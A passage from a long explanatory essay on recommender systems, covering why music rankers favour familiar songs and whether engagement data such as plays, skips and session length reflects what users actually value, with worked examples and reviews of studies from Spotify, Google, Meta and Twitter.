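But a first play on Deezer in 2022 is not necessarily a first hearing. Someone whose first reggae play in the data is a Bob Marley song may have heard it on the radio for thirty years. The popularity of first tracks may therefore be more evidence that people prefer familiar music. The researchers also dropped songs that people played only once, so their results leave out failed introductions, which might have followed a different pattern.

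### Easier to predict

A ranker can favour known songs even for a listener who enjoys old and new music equally. Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by engagement*, identifies two main sources of information for predicting whether a user will engage with an item: how often that user has engaged with similar items, such as earlier ones by the same author, and how often other users have engaged with the item itself. The service has plenty of evidence about a song the listener has played fifty times, but almost none about an unknown band's debut, so there it must rely on complicated models that compare the song with others.

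A prediction based on little evidence should stay close to the average, and this alone can keep new songs off the top of a list. Suppose a listener's enjoyment of both familiar and new songs follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The service's predictions have a correlation of 0.9 with enjoyment for 1,000 familiar songs and 0.4 for 100,000 new ones. If the predictions are as accurate as that evidence allows, the standard deviation of each group's predictions equals its correlation, so predictions for new songs cluster much more tightly around 0.

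| | Songs with an enjoyment above 2 | Songs with a predicted enjoyment above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 known songs | 23 | 13 |
| 100,000 new songs | 2,275 | 0.03 on average |

The catalogue holds about a hundred times as many excellent unfamiliar songs as excellent familiar ones, yet the songs with high predictions will almost always all be familiar. This happens even though the predictions are correct on average and the listener in this example has no preference for familiar songs. In reality, people also know many songs because they chose them, so the songs they know are better than average, which gives familiar songs a further advantage.

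New releases are at the greatest disadvantage. *Efficient off-policy evaluation of content blending in station-based music experiences*, a paper from Amazon, describes how their short listening histories bias a music station's algorithms against them, and treats deliberate promotion of new releases as one remedy. The podcast experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports the same explanation, since new shows did better once the system could learn sooner how listeners were responding, even though listeners' appetite for the familiar had not changed.

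Mehrotra (2021), in *Algorithmic Balancing of Familiarity, Similarity, & Discovery in Music Recommendations*, treats the choice between familiar and new songs as a conflict between objectives at Spotify. He proposes that familiarity helps to drive engagement in the short term, while including discovery in the objective lets the service influence how listening is spread across music suppliers. This argument for discovery concerns the company's interests more than the listener's. Similarity is a separate objective, since a song can resemble someone's favourites without being one they know. The playlist test by Anderson and colleagues ranked songs by closeness to a listener's taste, so it tested similarity.

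Mehrotra's method builds on ordered weighted averaging, which weights scores by their rank, from highest to lowest, instead of by objective. This favours balance. In an invented example, the weights are 0.2 for a song's highest score, 0.3 for its middle score and 0.5 for its lowest, so the lowest score counts most.

| | Familiarity | Similarity | Discovery | Ordinary average | Ordered weighted average |
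|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old favourite | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Half-known song | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.47 | 0.45 |

The old favourite wins on the ordinary average because its high familiarity score makes up for its low discovery score. The ordered average gives half the weight to each song's worst score, so the half-known song wins instead.

Mehrotra reports offline evaluations and live tests in which the method improved both satisfaction and discovery, despite strict trade-offs between them. Both can improve if, for instance, the old ranking gave familiar songs to people who would have been just as happy with new ones. But how much listeners benefit depends on what satisfaction means. *Mostra* (Bugliarello, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2022), a related Spotify project, used a week of listening by 10 million people and defined short-term satisfaction as the predicted chance that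 the user would finish the track. An improvement on that measure may mean only that the new songs were as inoffensive as the old ones.

### The price of a trial

A service can learn about an unfamiliar song by playing it, which costs something now and may pay off later. Suppose a known song is worth 0.7 to a listener each time it plays. A new song has a 30% chance of being worth 0.9 and is otherwise worth 0.33. The first play of the new song is then worth, on average,

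0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.33 = 0.50

which is 0.20 less than the known song. If one play reveals what the new song is worth, the service can keep it if it is good and return to the known song if it isn't. Each later play is therefore better by an average of

0.3 × (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.06

Four later plays are enough to recover the loss from the trial, since 0.20 / 0.06 is about 3.3. Over 50 later plays the net gain is 2.8, equivalent to four extra plays of the known song.

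A ranker that counts only the next play ranks the known song, at 0.70, above the new one, at 0.50. It does the same every day after that, because its estimate for the new song can't change until the song is tried. A better estimate for the average new song would not help, since 0.50 is already correct.

The calculation leaves out some benefits and losses. One listener's response also helps predict how similar listeners will respond, so a trial is worth more to the service than to any one listener. But if a song needs three hearings before listeners can tell whether they like it, the loss rises to about 0.60, and it takes ten later plays to make up for it. Several bad trials in a row may also drive a listener to another app, which rules out any later plays. A service should probably experiment more when someone is listening on a Sunday afternoon than when they are near the end of a run.

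Google has tested exploration on live users of platforms that serve billions of people. In *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems*, Chen and colleagues (2021) compared several ways of leading people to interests they had not shown before, including an extra reward for recommendations that succeeded. They concluded that people's long-term experience depended on serendipity, meaning recommendations that were both unfamiliar to the user and relevant, and that novelty alone was a poor target.

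An ordinary experiment tends to undervalue exploration. Suppose a test group sees more untried videos and some turn out to be excellent. The recommender then shows those videos to the control group too, so both groups benefit, but only the test group had to watch the bad ones. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2024) solved this problem on a short-video platform by randomly dividing the videos as well as the users. Each group of users could see only its own share of the videos, so one group's discoveries did not reach the other. With exploration, more videos gained an audience, and further live experiments linked a larger pool of such videos to better long-term results for users.

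These experiments are the strongest evidence that a ranker focused on immediate results explores too little, but they come from a setting that favours exploration. A viewer can swipe past a bad short video within seconds, whereas a bad song on Autoplay may play for three minutes if the listener's hands are busy. Su and colleagues also studied videos that were new to the platform, many of which might have been on subjects the viewers already followed. Their experiments therefore support trying out new items more directly than they support broadening viewers' tastes.

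### When recommendations produce their own evidence

The third explanation is early luck, which can make an item win even if people have no love of repetition and the items are equally good. Meta's *Instagram diversified notifications* (2020) illustrates this with a Pólya urn, in which someone draws a coloured ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. Suppose the urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball, representing two equally good artists, and each draw is a play. If the first draw is red, the chance of red on the next draw rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and after a second red it is 3/4. The shares eventually settle, but any split is equally likely, so there is a 20% chance that one of the artists will end up with more than 90% of the plays.

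Meta's engineers contrast this with a balancing process, which adds a ball of another colour after each draw and so leads to equal shares of each colour. They argue that self-reinforcing recommendations engage people strongly in the short run but bore them later, while balanced ones keep preferences broad but engage hardly anyone at first. They present both as toy models and look for something in between.

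A similar problem arises on Spotify's home page, which mixes music, podcasts and audiobooks. Designers can calibrate such a page, meaning that they make its mix match a target for each user, and can measure the mismatch as

C = Σ p(c) × ln(p(c) / q(c))

where p(c) is the target share of content type c and q(c) is its share of the page. Suppose past listening supplies the target, and someone's listening has been 98% music because the page offered little else. A page with 98% music and 2% podcasts then has a perfect score of 0, while one with 20% podcasts has a mismatch of 0.15. The formula penalises the very change that could show whether the person likes podcasts. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (2025) instead describes a system that learns the target mix from users' responses in different situations. This increased engagement, particularly with podcasts.

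Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) simulated the loop for a community of users. In their model, people choose partly by how much they expect to like an item and partly by how prominently the service displays it. The recommender treats these choices as evidence of taste and retrains on them. If it puts a song at the top of one person's list, that person is more likely to play it, and the play then becomes a reason to recommend the song to similar people. Compared with recommendations based on everyone's true preferences, this process made users' choices more alike without making the users better off.

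That result concerns similarity between people, so it does not by itself explain why one person keeps hearing songs they know. Knight's 2026 model comes closer, because in it a listener's liking for a style rises and then falls with exposure. In his own summary, *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, Knight points out that a play may show that a style is good, or only that the listener has heard enough of it to enjoy it. Low engagement may likewise mean that a style is bad, or that the listener needs more time with it.

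PsyPost's *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* describes two kinds of curator that Knight simulated. One understands how familiarity works but plans only for the short term, so it never invests in an unfamiliar style. This is the trial problem again, except that the reward takes longer to arrive. Knight notes that people may take years to appreciate a genre, far longer than companies' tests usually run. His example is hip-hop, which began at parties in the Bronx in the 1970s and took two decades to become the best-selling music in America. A recommender that tested it on disco fans in 1978 would have seen low engagement and dropped it.

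The other curator assumes that each style has a fixed quality and takes engagement as a measure of it. An invented example shows how its predictions can be perfect and still serve the listener badly. Suppose two styles are equally good, and the enjoyment of each play of a style depends on the number of times, f, that the listener hears that style in a month:

Enjoyment = 0.4 + 0.2f − 0.02f²

The listener hears eight songs a month.

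| Plays of style A and style B | Enjoyment per play of A | Enjoyment per play of B | Average over all eight plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 0 | 0.72 | 0.40 if tried | 0.72 |
| 7 and 1 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| 6 and 2 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| 4 and 4 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

A curator that plays only style A predicts 0.72 for it and 0.40 for style B. Both predictions are correct as long as it keeps playing only A, and they seem to justify that choice. Knight calls this a self-confirming equilibrium. The listener would enjoy an even mixture much more, but a brief test would not reveal that to the curator. Even with two plays of B a month, A still looks better, with 0.88 against 0.72 for B.

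Random errors help in this example. A curator that plays B once or twice a month by mistake gives the listener a rest from A and time to get used to B, raising average enjoyment from 0.72 to 0.79 or 0.84. Knight shows that in his model some noise in the predictions can improve listeners' long-run welfare, but too much harms it because the curator no longer uses the information it has. In a real catalogue, many random picks would be songs the listener would never come to like.

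These results come from models and depend on what the modellers assumed about people. Knight's result holds only if taste changes slowly and the service explores too little. Services such as Netflix and Spotify already explore to some extent, so additional random errors would probably help less than they do in the model. Planned exploration should also do better than errors, since it can focus on styles with a reasonable chance of success.

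Knight also cites the film industry, where 2025 was the first year since 2011 in which no superhero film took more than $700 million worldwide. Audience fatigue with repetition could explain this, but so could weaker films. The short-lived effects in the podcast experiment by Holtz and colleagues are weak evidence against a fast-acting loop, but not against one that works over years.

### Do streaming services play safe?

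Journalists often combine all three explanations when they accuse Spotify of choosing safe songs to keep people listening. In *The algorithm failed music*, published by The Verge in November 2025, O'Brien writes that the service "serves up the safest songs possible to keep you from pressing stop".

O'Brien's evidence about Spotify's motives comes from *Mood Machine*, a book by the journalist Liz Pelly. A former employee recalls in the book that Spotify's co-founder Daniel Ek said "our only competitor is silence", and that the leadership thought most listeners wanted a soundtrack to their day more than music. If the recollection is accurate, it is some evidence of how executives saw the business, but not of how the ranker weighs a familiar song against a new one.

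The essay also cites a survey by MIDiA Research, a market research firm, for the claims that people who rely more on algorithms hear less music and that people aged 16 to 24 are less likely than those aged 25 to 34 to have discovered an artist they love in the past year. The age comparison is on the web page for MIDiA's *All eyes, no ears*, a report based on 10,000 consumers. The claim about algorithms is not on that page, in MIDiA's press release, or in the articles its analysts Cirisano and Jones wrote about the report.

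The report is about social media, and its published findings on streaming are rather favourable. Of people who prefer to discover music on a streaming service, 74% go on to stream more by an artist they have found, compared with 48% of those who prefer TikTok. Keen listeners may be more likely to name a streaming service, so the service may not be the cause of the difference. Young people are not losing interest in new music either. According to Jones, 55% of 16- to 24-year-olds say they have become more interested in finding it, compared with 46% of all consumers. In *Music discovery is not dead, just evolving*, MIDiA does criticise algorithmic playlists, but for making discovery passive and leading to less repeat listening, which is nearly the opposite of O'Brien's complaint.

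Spotify also took more risks with its playlists than the charge of always choosing the safest song implies, at least for a time. Aguiar (2025) describes a study of its playlists between 2017 and 2020. As Spotify added playlists, it used the extra room to test proportionately more songs from independent labels, whose share of its promotion of new music rose from 38% to 55%. Compared with playlists run by the major labels, Spotify's promoted new independent songs more than their later success would have justified. Spotify may have had commercial reasons, since a larger independent share reduces its dependence on the major labels. These were also mostly songs new to the market, so the findings are weak evidence of what Autoplay chooses for a person with ten years of listening history.

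Cunningham argues that executives at large platforms care most about long-run retention and would give up a good deal of engagement to get it. Spotify says it optimises for long-term satisfaction instead of short-term clicks. This makes O'Brien's account of the goal too simple. But optimising for retention can also favour familiar songs, and a company's description of its aims is weak evidence about its software. Bugliarello and colleagues at least show that Spotify's researchers have worked on combining predicted completion with discovery, exposure for emerging artists and tracks the company wants to promote. The effect on listeners depends on the weights, which Spotify does not publish.

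Complaints about safe recommendations are often about popular songs. KQED's Morgan Sung described how Sabrina Carpenter's hit "Espresso" played after unrelated music so often that listeners suspected a secret deal with Spotify. The University of Melbourne's *Is Spotify's AI 'killing' Australian music* summarises a study of more than 2 million tracks, which found that algorithms help keep it hard for less-established artists to break through. But a popular song may still be new to a particular listener, so testing whether the service favours familiar items would require comparing known and unknown songs of similar popularity for the same person.

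### Experiments that would separate the causes

A service cannot use total listening to tell the explanations apart, because a listener who loves old songs and a ranker that never offers new ones can produce the same log. To do that, it would have to change one cause at a time.

A music service could measure the taste for familiarity by choosing unfamiliar songs that each listener is expected to like about equally, then randomly assigning each song to be played one, three or six times over a few months. If people afterwards return more often to the songs they heard six times, repetition itself has increased their liking. The Discover Weekly experiment used this idea with 19 listeners. An experiment with 100,000 could also show how many plays it takes for liking to peak, and whether the peak comes later for difficult music.

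To measure the role of prediction, the service could give the ranker better information about new songs and change nothing else. It could ask a random sample of users to listen to and rate new songs, then let the ranker use these ratings for some of the other users. If the share of familiar songs in those users' recommendations falls and they are at least as satisfied, missing information about new songs was part of the reason for the high share. If both the share and satisfaction fall, the high share may have been justified.

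Testing for the feedback loop would take longer. The service could train one recommender only on plays from randomised placements and another on all plays, and retrain each for a year on a separate group of listeners. Both would need the same amount of data, because random placements supply far fewer plays and less data would itself push a recommender towards familiar songs. If the share of familiar songs rose with each retraining in the second group but not in the first, that would be good evidence of a loop. The two groups would also need separate sets of songs, as in Google's experiment, or discoveries in one group would affect the other.

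The causes can reinforce one another, so it would be best to combine these tests. Suppose familiar songs make up 80% of recommendations. Better information about new songs might lower this to 70%, and cleaner training data might lower it to 75%. Both together might lower it to 55%, because the ranker would have good information about new songs and its training data would no longer be skewed by its own past recommendations. The two changes would then explain 25 percentage points, rather than the 15 suggested by adding up their separate effects. The remaining 55% would be a better estimate of how much familiar music people want, though it would still reflect tastes that years of recommendations had helped to form.

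## Does behaviour show what users value?

An experiment could measure exactly how often listeners return to familiar songs without showing whether they are glad they did. Anyone who relies on revealed preference infers that they are glad from the fact that they returned. But most people have at some point watched one more episode against their better judgement and regretted it the next morning. Logged behaviour is a reasonable guide to what users value if such choices are rare. If they are common, and more common with some items than others, a recommender trained on behaviour learns to recommend things people regret choosing as well as things they like.

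### An impulsive self and a reflective one

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to the host of a party. A guest who has emptied a bowl of crisps may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl away. A well-meaning host who always refills the bowl makes a guest who wanted it gone worse off. In the paper's model, the platform likewise tries only to make users happy, so any harm comes from misreading what they do.

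Each user in the model has two decision-makers. The impulsive one, system 1, reacts only to the current item. With probability p, the item appeals to system 1 enough that the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the reflective one, system 2, decides whether to continue. While system 2 is interested, it gets an average value of v from each item, and after each item it remains interested with probability q. For every item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else they could have been doing. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content and q its span.

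A session therefore has two parts. Until system 2 has had enough, the user consumes 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that the user continues only while system 1 stays hooked, for p/(1 − p) more items on average, and loses W on each. Adding the two parts gives

Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 can foresee all this, so the user doesn't open the app if the expected utility is negative. Both quantities are then zero. The next table uses invented values, with v = 2 and W = 1 throughout.

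| Content | p | q | Items per session | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.80 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.50 | 0.80 | 6 | 4 |
| Much more moreish | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| Slightly more moreish still | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.89 | 9 | 9 |

Two of these rows have sessions of nine items, but the user gets nine times as much value from one as from the other. A platform that looked only at session length could not tell them apart. The fourth row is what Kleinberg and colleagues describe as going "cold turkey", in which sessions get steadily longer until the user suddenly quits.

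They also prove that if the platform can change only the moreishness, the setting that produces the longest sessions gives the user zero utility. This weakens the case for retention as a proxy. A user's return shows only that the service is better than nothing, so someone could come back for years while gaining almost nothing.

### Crisps and salad

Moreish content isn't always bad for people, since what makes it moreish may also make it more enjoyable. Suppose that in the example above the value of each item is 2 + p, rising with moreishness. With q still at 0.8, utility rises from 5 to a peak of about 6.5, when p is 0.55 and sessions last about six items. A platform that keeps pursuing longer sessions will reach about 14 items, where utility has fallen to zero. Other over-optimised proxies produce the same rise and fall, but here the cause is psychological.

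Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content is not the best for the user, it must be more moreish than the best content, or hold the user's interest for longer while being worth less per item, or both. The second case doesn't require weakness of will. Their example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

Engagement and utility nearly agree for content that the researchers liken to salad, where nothing is very moreish and everything has about the same value. If p is never above α, and the average value of every available kind of content is within β of some level v₀, then maximising engagement costs the user at most

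2β × (session length that is best for the user) + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

With α and β both at 0.1, v₀ at 2 and an ideal session of five items, this comes to about 1.2, compared with a total utility of about 5. The actual loss may be much smaller, but users could lose up to a quarter of the benefit even when content comes close to meeting both conditions.

A platform can't observe p, q or v, but it can look for signs of them. It could ask a sample of users how they felt about a session. In the model, users are happier after very long sessions than after shorter ones if interest usually outlasts the hook (q above p), and less happy if it doesn't. The platform could also suggest a break partway through a session, since people who were only hooked will tend to leave, while people who are still interested will carry on. Or it could check whether fewer people open the app at all when sessions are longer.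 Each test depends on assumptions about people, such as that a break gives the reflective self a chance to decide.

Showing more recommendations at once also makes it more likely that one will hook the viewer. If each thumbnail has a 10% chance of doing so, a screen with ten hooks 65% of viewers. But more options also give system 2 something better to choose from, so the best number for the user is usually more than one. Maximising engagement tends to lead to a higher number than is best for the user, although Kleinberg and colleagues found exceptions.

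### Temptation and its alternatives

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, model which items people choose instead of how long they stay. Each item has some enrichment, which is the value a person gets from it, and some temptation, which is appeal unrelated to that value. The person picks the option with the highest

Choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

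One of the options is always something outside the app. Ratings that people give afterwards follow the same formula with a higher λ, on the assumption that people reflect more when rating an item than when choosing one.

A service might recommend the most enriching items, but people may not choose them. One of the three researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* as their first Netflix DVD and returned it unwatched four months later. They eventually watched it on a 15-hour flight, with little else to do.

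In this invented example, λ is 0.25 and the alternative is scrolling through bad news, with an enrichment of 1 and a temptation of 6, which gives it a choice score of 4.75.

| Recommendation | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Result | Enrichment gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious documentary | 10 | 2 | 4.00 | Person scrolls instead | 1 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 5 | 5.25 | Person watches it | 6 |
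| Cat videos | 2 | 9 | 7.25 | Person watches them | 2 |

The popular science show is the best recommendation, because it is tempting enough for the person to choose it over the alternative and is still worth watching. Adding the cat videos would reduce the person's gain from 6 to 2, even though in standard theory an extra option can't hurt, since people can ignore it.

Anwar and colleagues prove that the best policy is to recommend, each time, the item with the highest expected enrichment after allowing for the chance that the person does something else. The proof assumes that the service has complete information except about which outside option is available at that moment. For a student who should be revising for an exam, the best recommendation may be something dull, or nothing. Uğurel and Yabe apply a similar idea to leisure trips. Their rules let a recommender withhold a suggestion that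 seems too likely to leave the person worse off, which reduced the share of people harmed by roughly 30% in their simulation.

The evidence for the temptation model also comes from simulations. With 1,000 simulated users and 250 items, the proposed method did better than ranking by clicks, ratings, enrichment alone or temptation alone. The researchers then used real film ratings from MovieLens, assuming that temptation had not influenced them. The MovieLens data doesn't record which films people were offered and which they chose, so the researchers simulated both, with viewers choosing according to the model. The method was designed for people who choose this way, so it should do well with these simulated viewers, and the test can't show whether real viewers follow the model.

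In one of the simulations, ranking by clicks gave people more enrichment than ranking by ratings when the alternatives outside the app were poor, because it kept them away from something worse. A recommender trained on clicks is therefore not necessarily the worst choice, even when people are tempted.

### Do people act against their own judgement?

Some evidence comes from people's attempts to control their own behaviour. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song describe a randomised experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. Giving some participants the option to limit their future screen time substantially reduced their use. Others were paid to use social media less for a while and kept using it less after the payments ended, which suggests that part of their use was habit. The researchers fitted an economic model to these results and attributed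 31% of social media use to self-control problems.

That percentage depends on the model, but a defender of revealed preference would find the effect of the limits harder to dismiss. Setting a limit is also a choice, and someone who always did what they wanted would have no use for one. Some participants may have set limits because the study had made them think about their phones, but their behaviour was still inconsistent, and a log of their screen time alone would not have shown that inconsistency.

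Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman studied the DVD rental service Quickflix in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (2009). Anwar and colleagues cite it as evidence that the order in which customers watched films departed from the preferences they had expressed when queueing them. Kleinberg and colleagues also point to experiments in which people who gave up social media seemed no less happy, and in some cases happier. If time spent were a good measure of value, people should be noticeably worse off without a service they use for an hour a day.

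### Twitter's ranking and what its users wanted

None of these studies surveyed people about the particular items a recommender chose for them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did so for Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, an audit that also appeared in a journal in 2025. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users through an online platform for paid research. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and hid them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed.

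Participants then saw both sets of tweets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they said what emotions its author expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged how partisan the tweet was, whether it expressed hostility towards the other side, and how it made them feel about each side. The table gives the differences between the engagement-based and chronological tweets in standard deviations.

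| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's or author's opponents | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
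| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement-based ranking made people spend more time on the service. But the audit found that users said they wanted the tweets it selected only very slightly more than the chronological ones, and wanted its political tweets less. Engagement and stated preference therefore moved in opposite directions for political tweets, though the small overall advantage suggests the ranking did somewhat better on other subjects.

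The chronological feed came entirely from accounts the participants followed, so their choice of accounts could not fully explain the additional anger in the engagement-based feed. Earlier studies had found that emotional posts get more engagement, but left open the possibility that people simply follow emotional accounts. Over longer periods, the effects of ranking and of users' own choices are harder to separate, because the ranking also influences whom people decide to follow.

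Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same answers. They gave each of a person's roughly 20 tweets a score of 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed had less anger, sadness and partisanship than the engagement-based feed, and more happiness. Because the tweets were chosen using people's stated preferences, the feed necessarily scored higher on those preferences, so the exercise couldn't test whether people would be more satisfied after using such a feed.

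It did reduce exposure to opposing views, because the fall in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility fell because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. How readers felt about either side did not differ significantly between the two feeds.

Some of this narrowing may be avoidable. With only three possible scores, many tweets tie, and the first version broke ties at random. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards political opponents, hostile content fell sharply without increasing people's exposure to their own side. A real platform could also choose from far more than 20 tweets, including more civil ones from the reader's opponents. Half of the tweets in the audit were there because the engagement-based ranking had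 picked them.

The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users generally, and rating 20 tweets one by one is unlike scrolling past them. The audit also measured reactions at a single moment. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the ranking had no significant effect on how people felt about their political opponents after up to three months. The audit is therefore better evidence of what the ranking selected and whether people wanted it than of any lasting change in users. Newer evidence on whether engagement matches what people want is mixed. The findings in Stanford HAI's 2026 report on X agree with the audit's, but engagement and satisfaction rose together in Meta's test of survey-trained ranking.

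### Satisfaction with music

In *Understanding and Evaluating User Satisfaction with Music Discovery* (2018), Garcia-Gathright, St. Thomas and colleagues at Spotify used interviews, surveys and listening logs to find out which behaviour goes with satisfaction when people try new music. They found that behaviour depends on the listener's goal. Some people want to enjoy the recommended songs straight away, while others use them as a starting point for exploring. Three things helped to estimate satisfaction: the listener's goal, how unusual their behaviour was for them, and their strongest interaction with any single track.

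These findings imply that adding up plays and skips can give the wrong idea of what users value. Suppose two people each get a playlist of 30 new songs. One skips 29, then saves the last and plays it all week. The other lets all 30 play while cleaning the kitchen and never returns to any. The second person has a perfect completion rate, but if both wanted to discover music they liked, only the first succeeded. Comparing a person's skip rate with their usual rate matters for a similar reason. Skipping 40% of a playlist is a good sign for someone who usually skips 60%, but a bad one for someone who usually skips 10%.

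The study is eight years old and predates Spotify's language-model recommenders. Later research has revealed more about skips than about satisfaction. *Why People Skip Music?* (2023) trained a model to predict skips in Spotify listening sessions and found that features of the user's behaviour contributed most to its predictions, ahead of the content and the listening context. A skip may therefore reveal more about how someone is listening at the time than about the song. *The Skipping Behavior of Users of Music Streaming Services* (2019) notes that most skips come in the first few seconds, which suggests that listeners can judge a song negatively quickly. These findings are compatible, because someone looking for one particular song will reject many good ones within seconds.

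Satisfaction with a whole list is also different from liking the songs on it. Robinson's *People know how diverse their music recommendations should be; why don't we?* reports user studies in which accuracy metrics did not capture people's overall satisfaction with a list. *User Intents and Satisfaction with Slate Recommendations* points out that a music home page combines rows with different purposes, such as exploring new music and getting back to something recent. A ten-second visit is a success if the user wanted to get back to something recent, but probably a failure if they wanted to explore.

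Returning to a song may be better evidence than finishing it that a listener values it. *Practical Evaluation of Repeated Recommendations in Personalized Music Discovery* (Manolovitz and Ogihara, 2020) reports a Discover Weekly experiment in which 19 listeners rated each new song when they heard it. They later returned most often to songs they had liked, less often to songs they felt neutral about, and least often to songs they had disliked. But the returns were self-reported, so people who remembered liking a song may have been more likely to remember playing it again.

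### From tweets to songs

The gap between Twitter's ranking and what people wanted was clearest for political tweets. Songs rarely make people angry with each other, and listeners gain little status by arguing with a song. Music is probably more like non-political tweets, for which engagement seems to have been a better guide to what people wanted. Listeners can also reject a song within seconds, so their skips and repeats should reflect their taste fairly well when they are paying attention.

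Background listening also makes regret less likely, because people can do other things while music plays. This lowers W, the value they lose with each unwanted item. When p is 0.8, a session continues for four unwanted items on average. The user loses a total of 4 over these items if W is 1, but only 0.4 if W is 0.1.

But a lack of regret doesn't mean that listening time is a good measure of value, because engagement and utility can still diverge in the other way. Suppose W is 0.1 and a listener has a free evening. An album worth 2 per song holds their interest for five songs, and a pleasant playlist worth 0.3 per song holds it for 20. The playlist produces four times as much listening but a utility of only 4, compared with 9.5 for the album. The listener wouldn't regret the playlist, and would probably tell a survey that it wasn't a waste of time. To detect the difference, the service would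 have to ask whether they would rather have heard something else, or which of last month's songs they would miss.

The two-selves model also poorly describes someone who isn't choosing at all. When Autoplay runs in an empty kitchen, no one is impulsively choosing the next song. The formula can treat this as a high p, since the music continues without a decision, but the remedies for temptation would not help. A service could get better evidence by giving less weight to plays when the person hasn't touched the app for an hour.

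A music service could test these distinctions by asking a random sample of listeners the next day how satisfying a session was, then comparing their answers with session length separately for organic and programmed listening. If longer sessions were more satisfying only for organic listening, the service should weight a minute of organic listening differently from a minute of programmed listening.

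### Why trust the reflective answer?

Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that they treat system 2's preferences as the person's "actual" ones. A critic may ask why people's survey answers should count for more than the music they choose. Someone tired after work may get more from a familiar pop song than from the string quartet they approve of in principle, and calling the pop song a temptation may just be snobbery. The Twitter audit found that reflective preferences can also be partisan.

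Behavioural data alone can't resolve the critic's objection. In the model by Anwar and colleagues, suppose that λ, the weight on enrichment, is 0.25 for choices and 0.75 for ratings, and that an item has a choice score of 7 and a rating score of 5. The item then has an enrichment of 4 and a temptation of 8. But the same scores fit equally well with the two labels swapped, so that choices reflect enrichment more than ratings do and the item's enrichment is 8. Anwar and colleagues rule this out by assuming that ratings reflect enrichment more than choices do, which is what the critic disputes.

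They suggest letting users decide at the outset which kind of recommender they want, and predict that users would always pick the one that serves their reflective goals, because the reflective self would be choosing. This is a reasonable way to respect people's autonomy, but it doesn't settle which self is right, since the same person might choose differently if asked at midnight, halfway through a series.

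A better reply is to compare what people choose with what they think before and after choosing. Suppose a listener plans to hear a Mahler symphony but plays chart hits all evening instead. If they wish the next day that they had played the Mahler, their judgements before and after both conflict with the choice, and temptation is a good explanation. If they enjoyed the evening and take the symphony off their list, the plan was probably an aspiration they didn't really share. The later judgement deserves more weight than the plan because the person now knows what the evening was like. People who set limits on their phones are willing to give something up to enforce their considered judgements, which is a further reason to take such judgements seriously.

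This is a reason to give some weight to reflective judgements, but not to every survey answer. Ratings and plays may differ because of circumstances, since people can rate a demanding album higher and still want something simpler at the gym without contradicting themselves. People also remember selectively, and may say what they think they ought to. A one-tap answer given seconds after a tweet or a song may involve little more reflection than a click.
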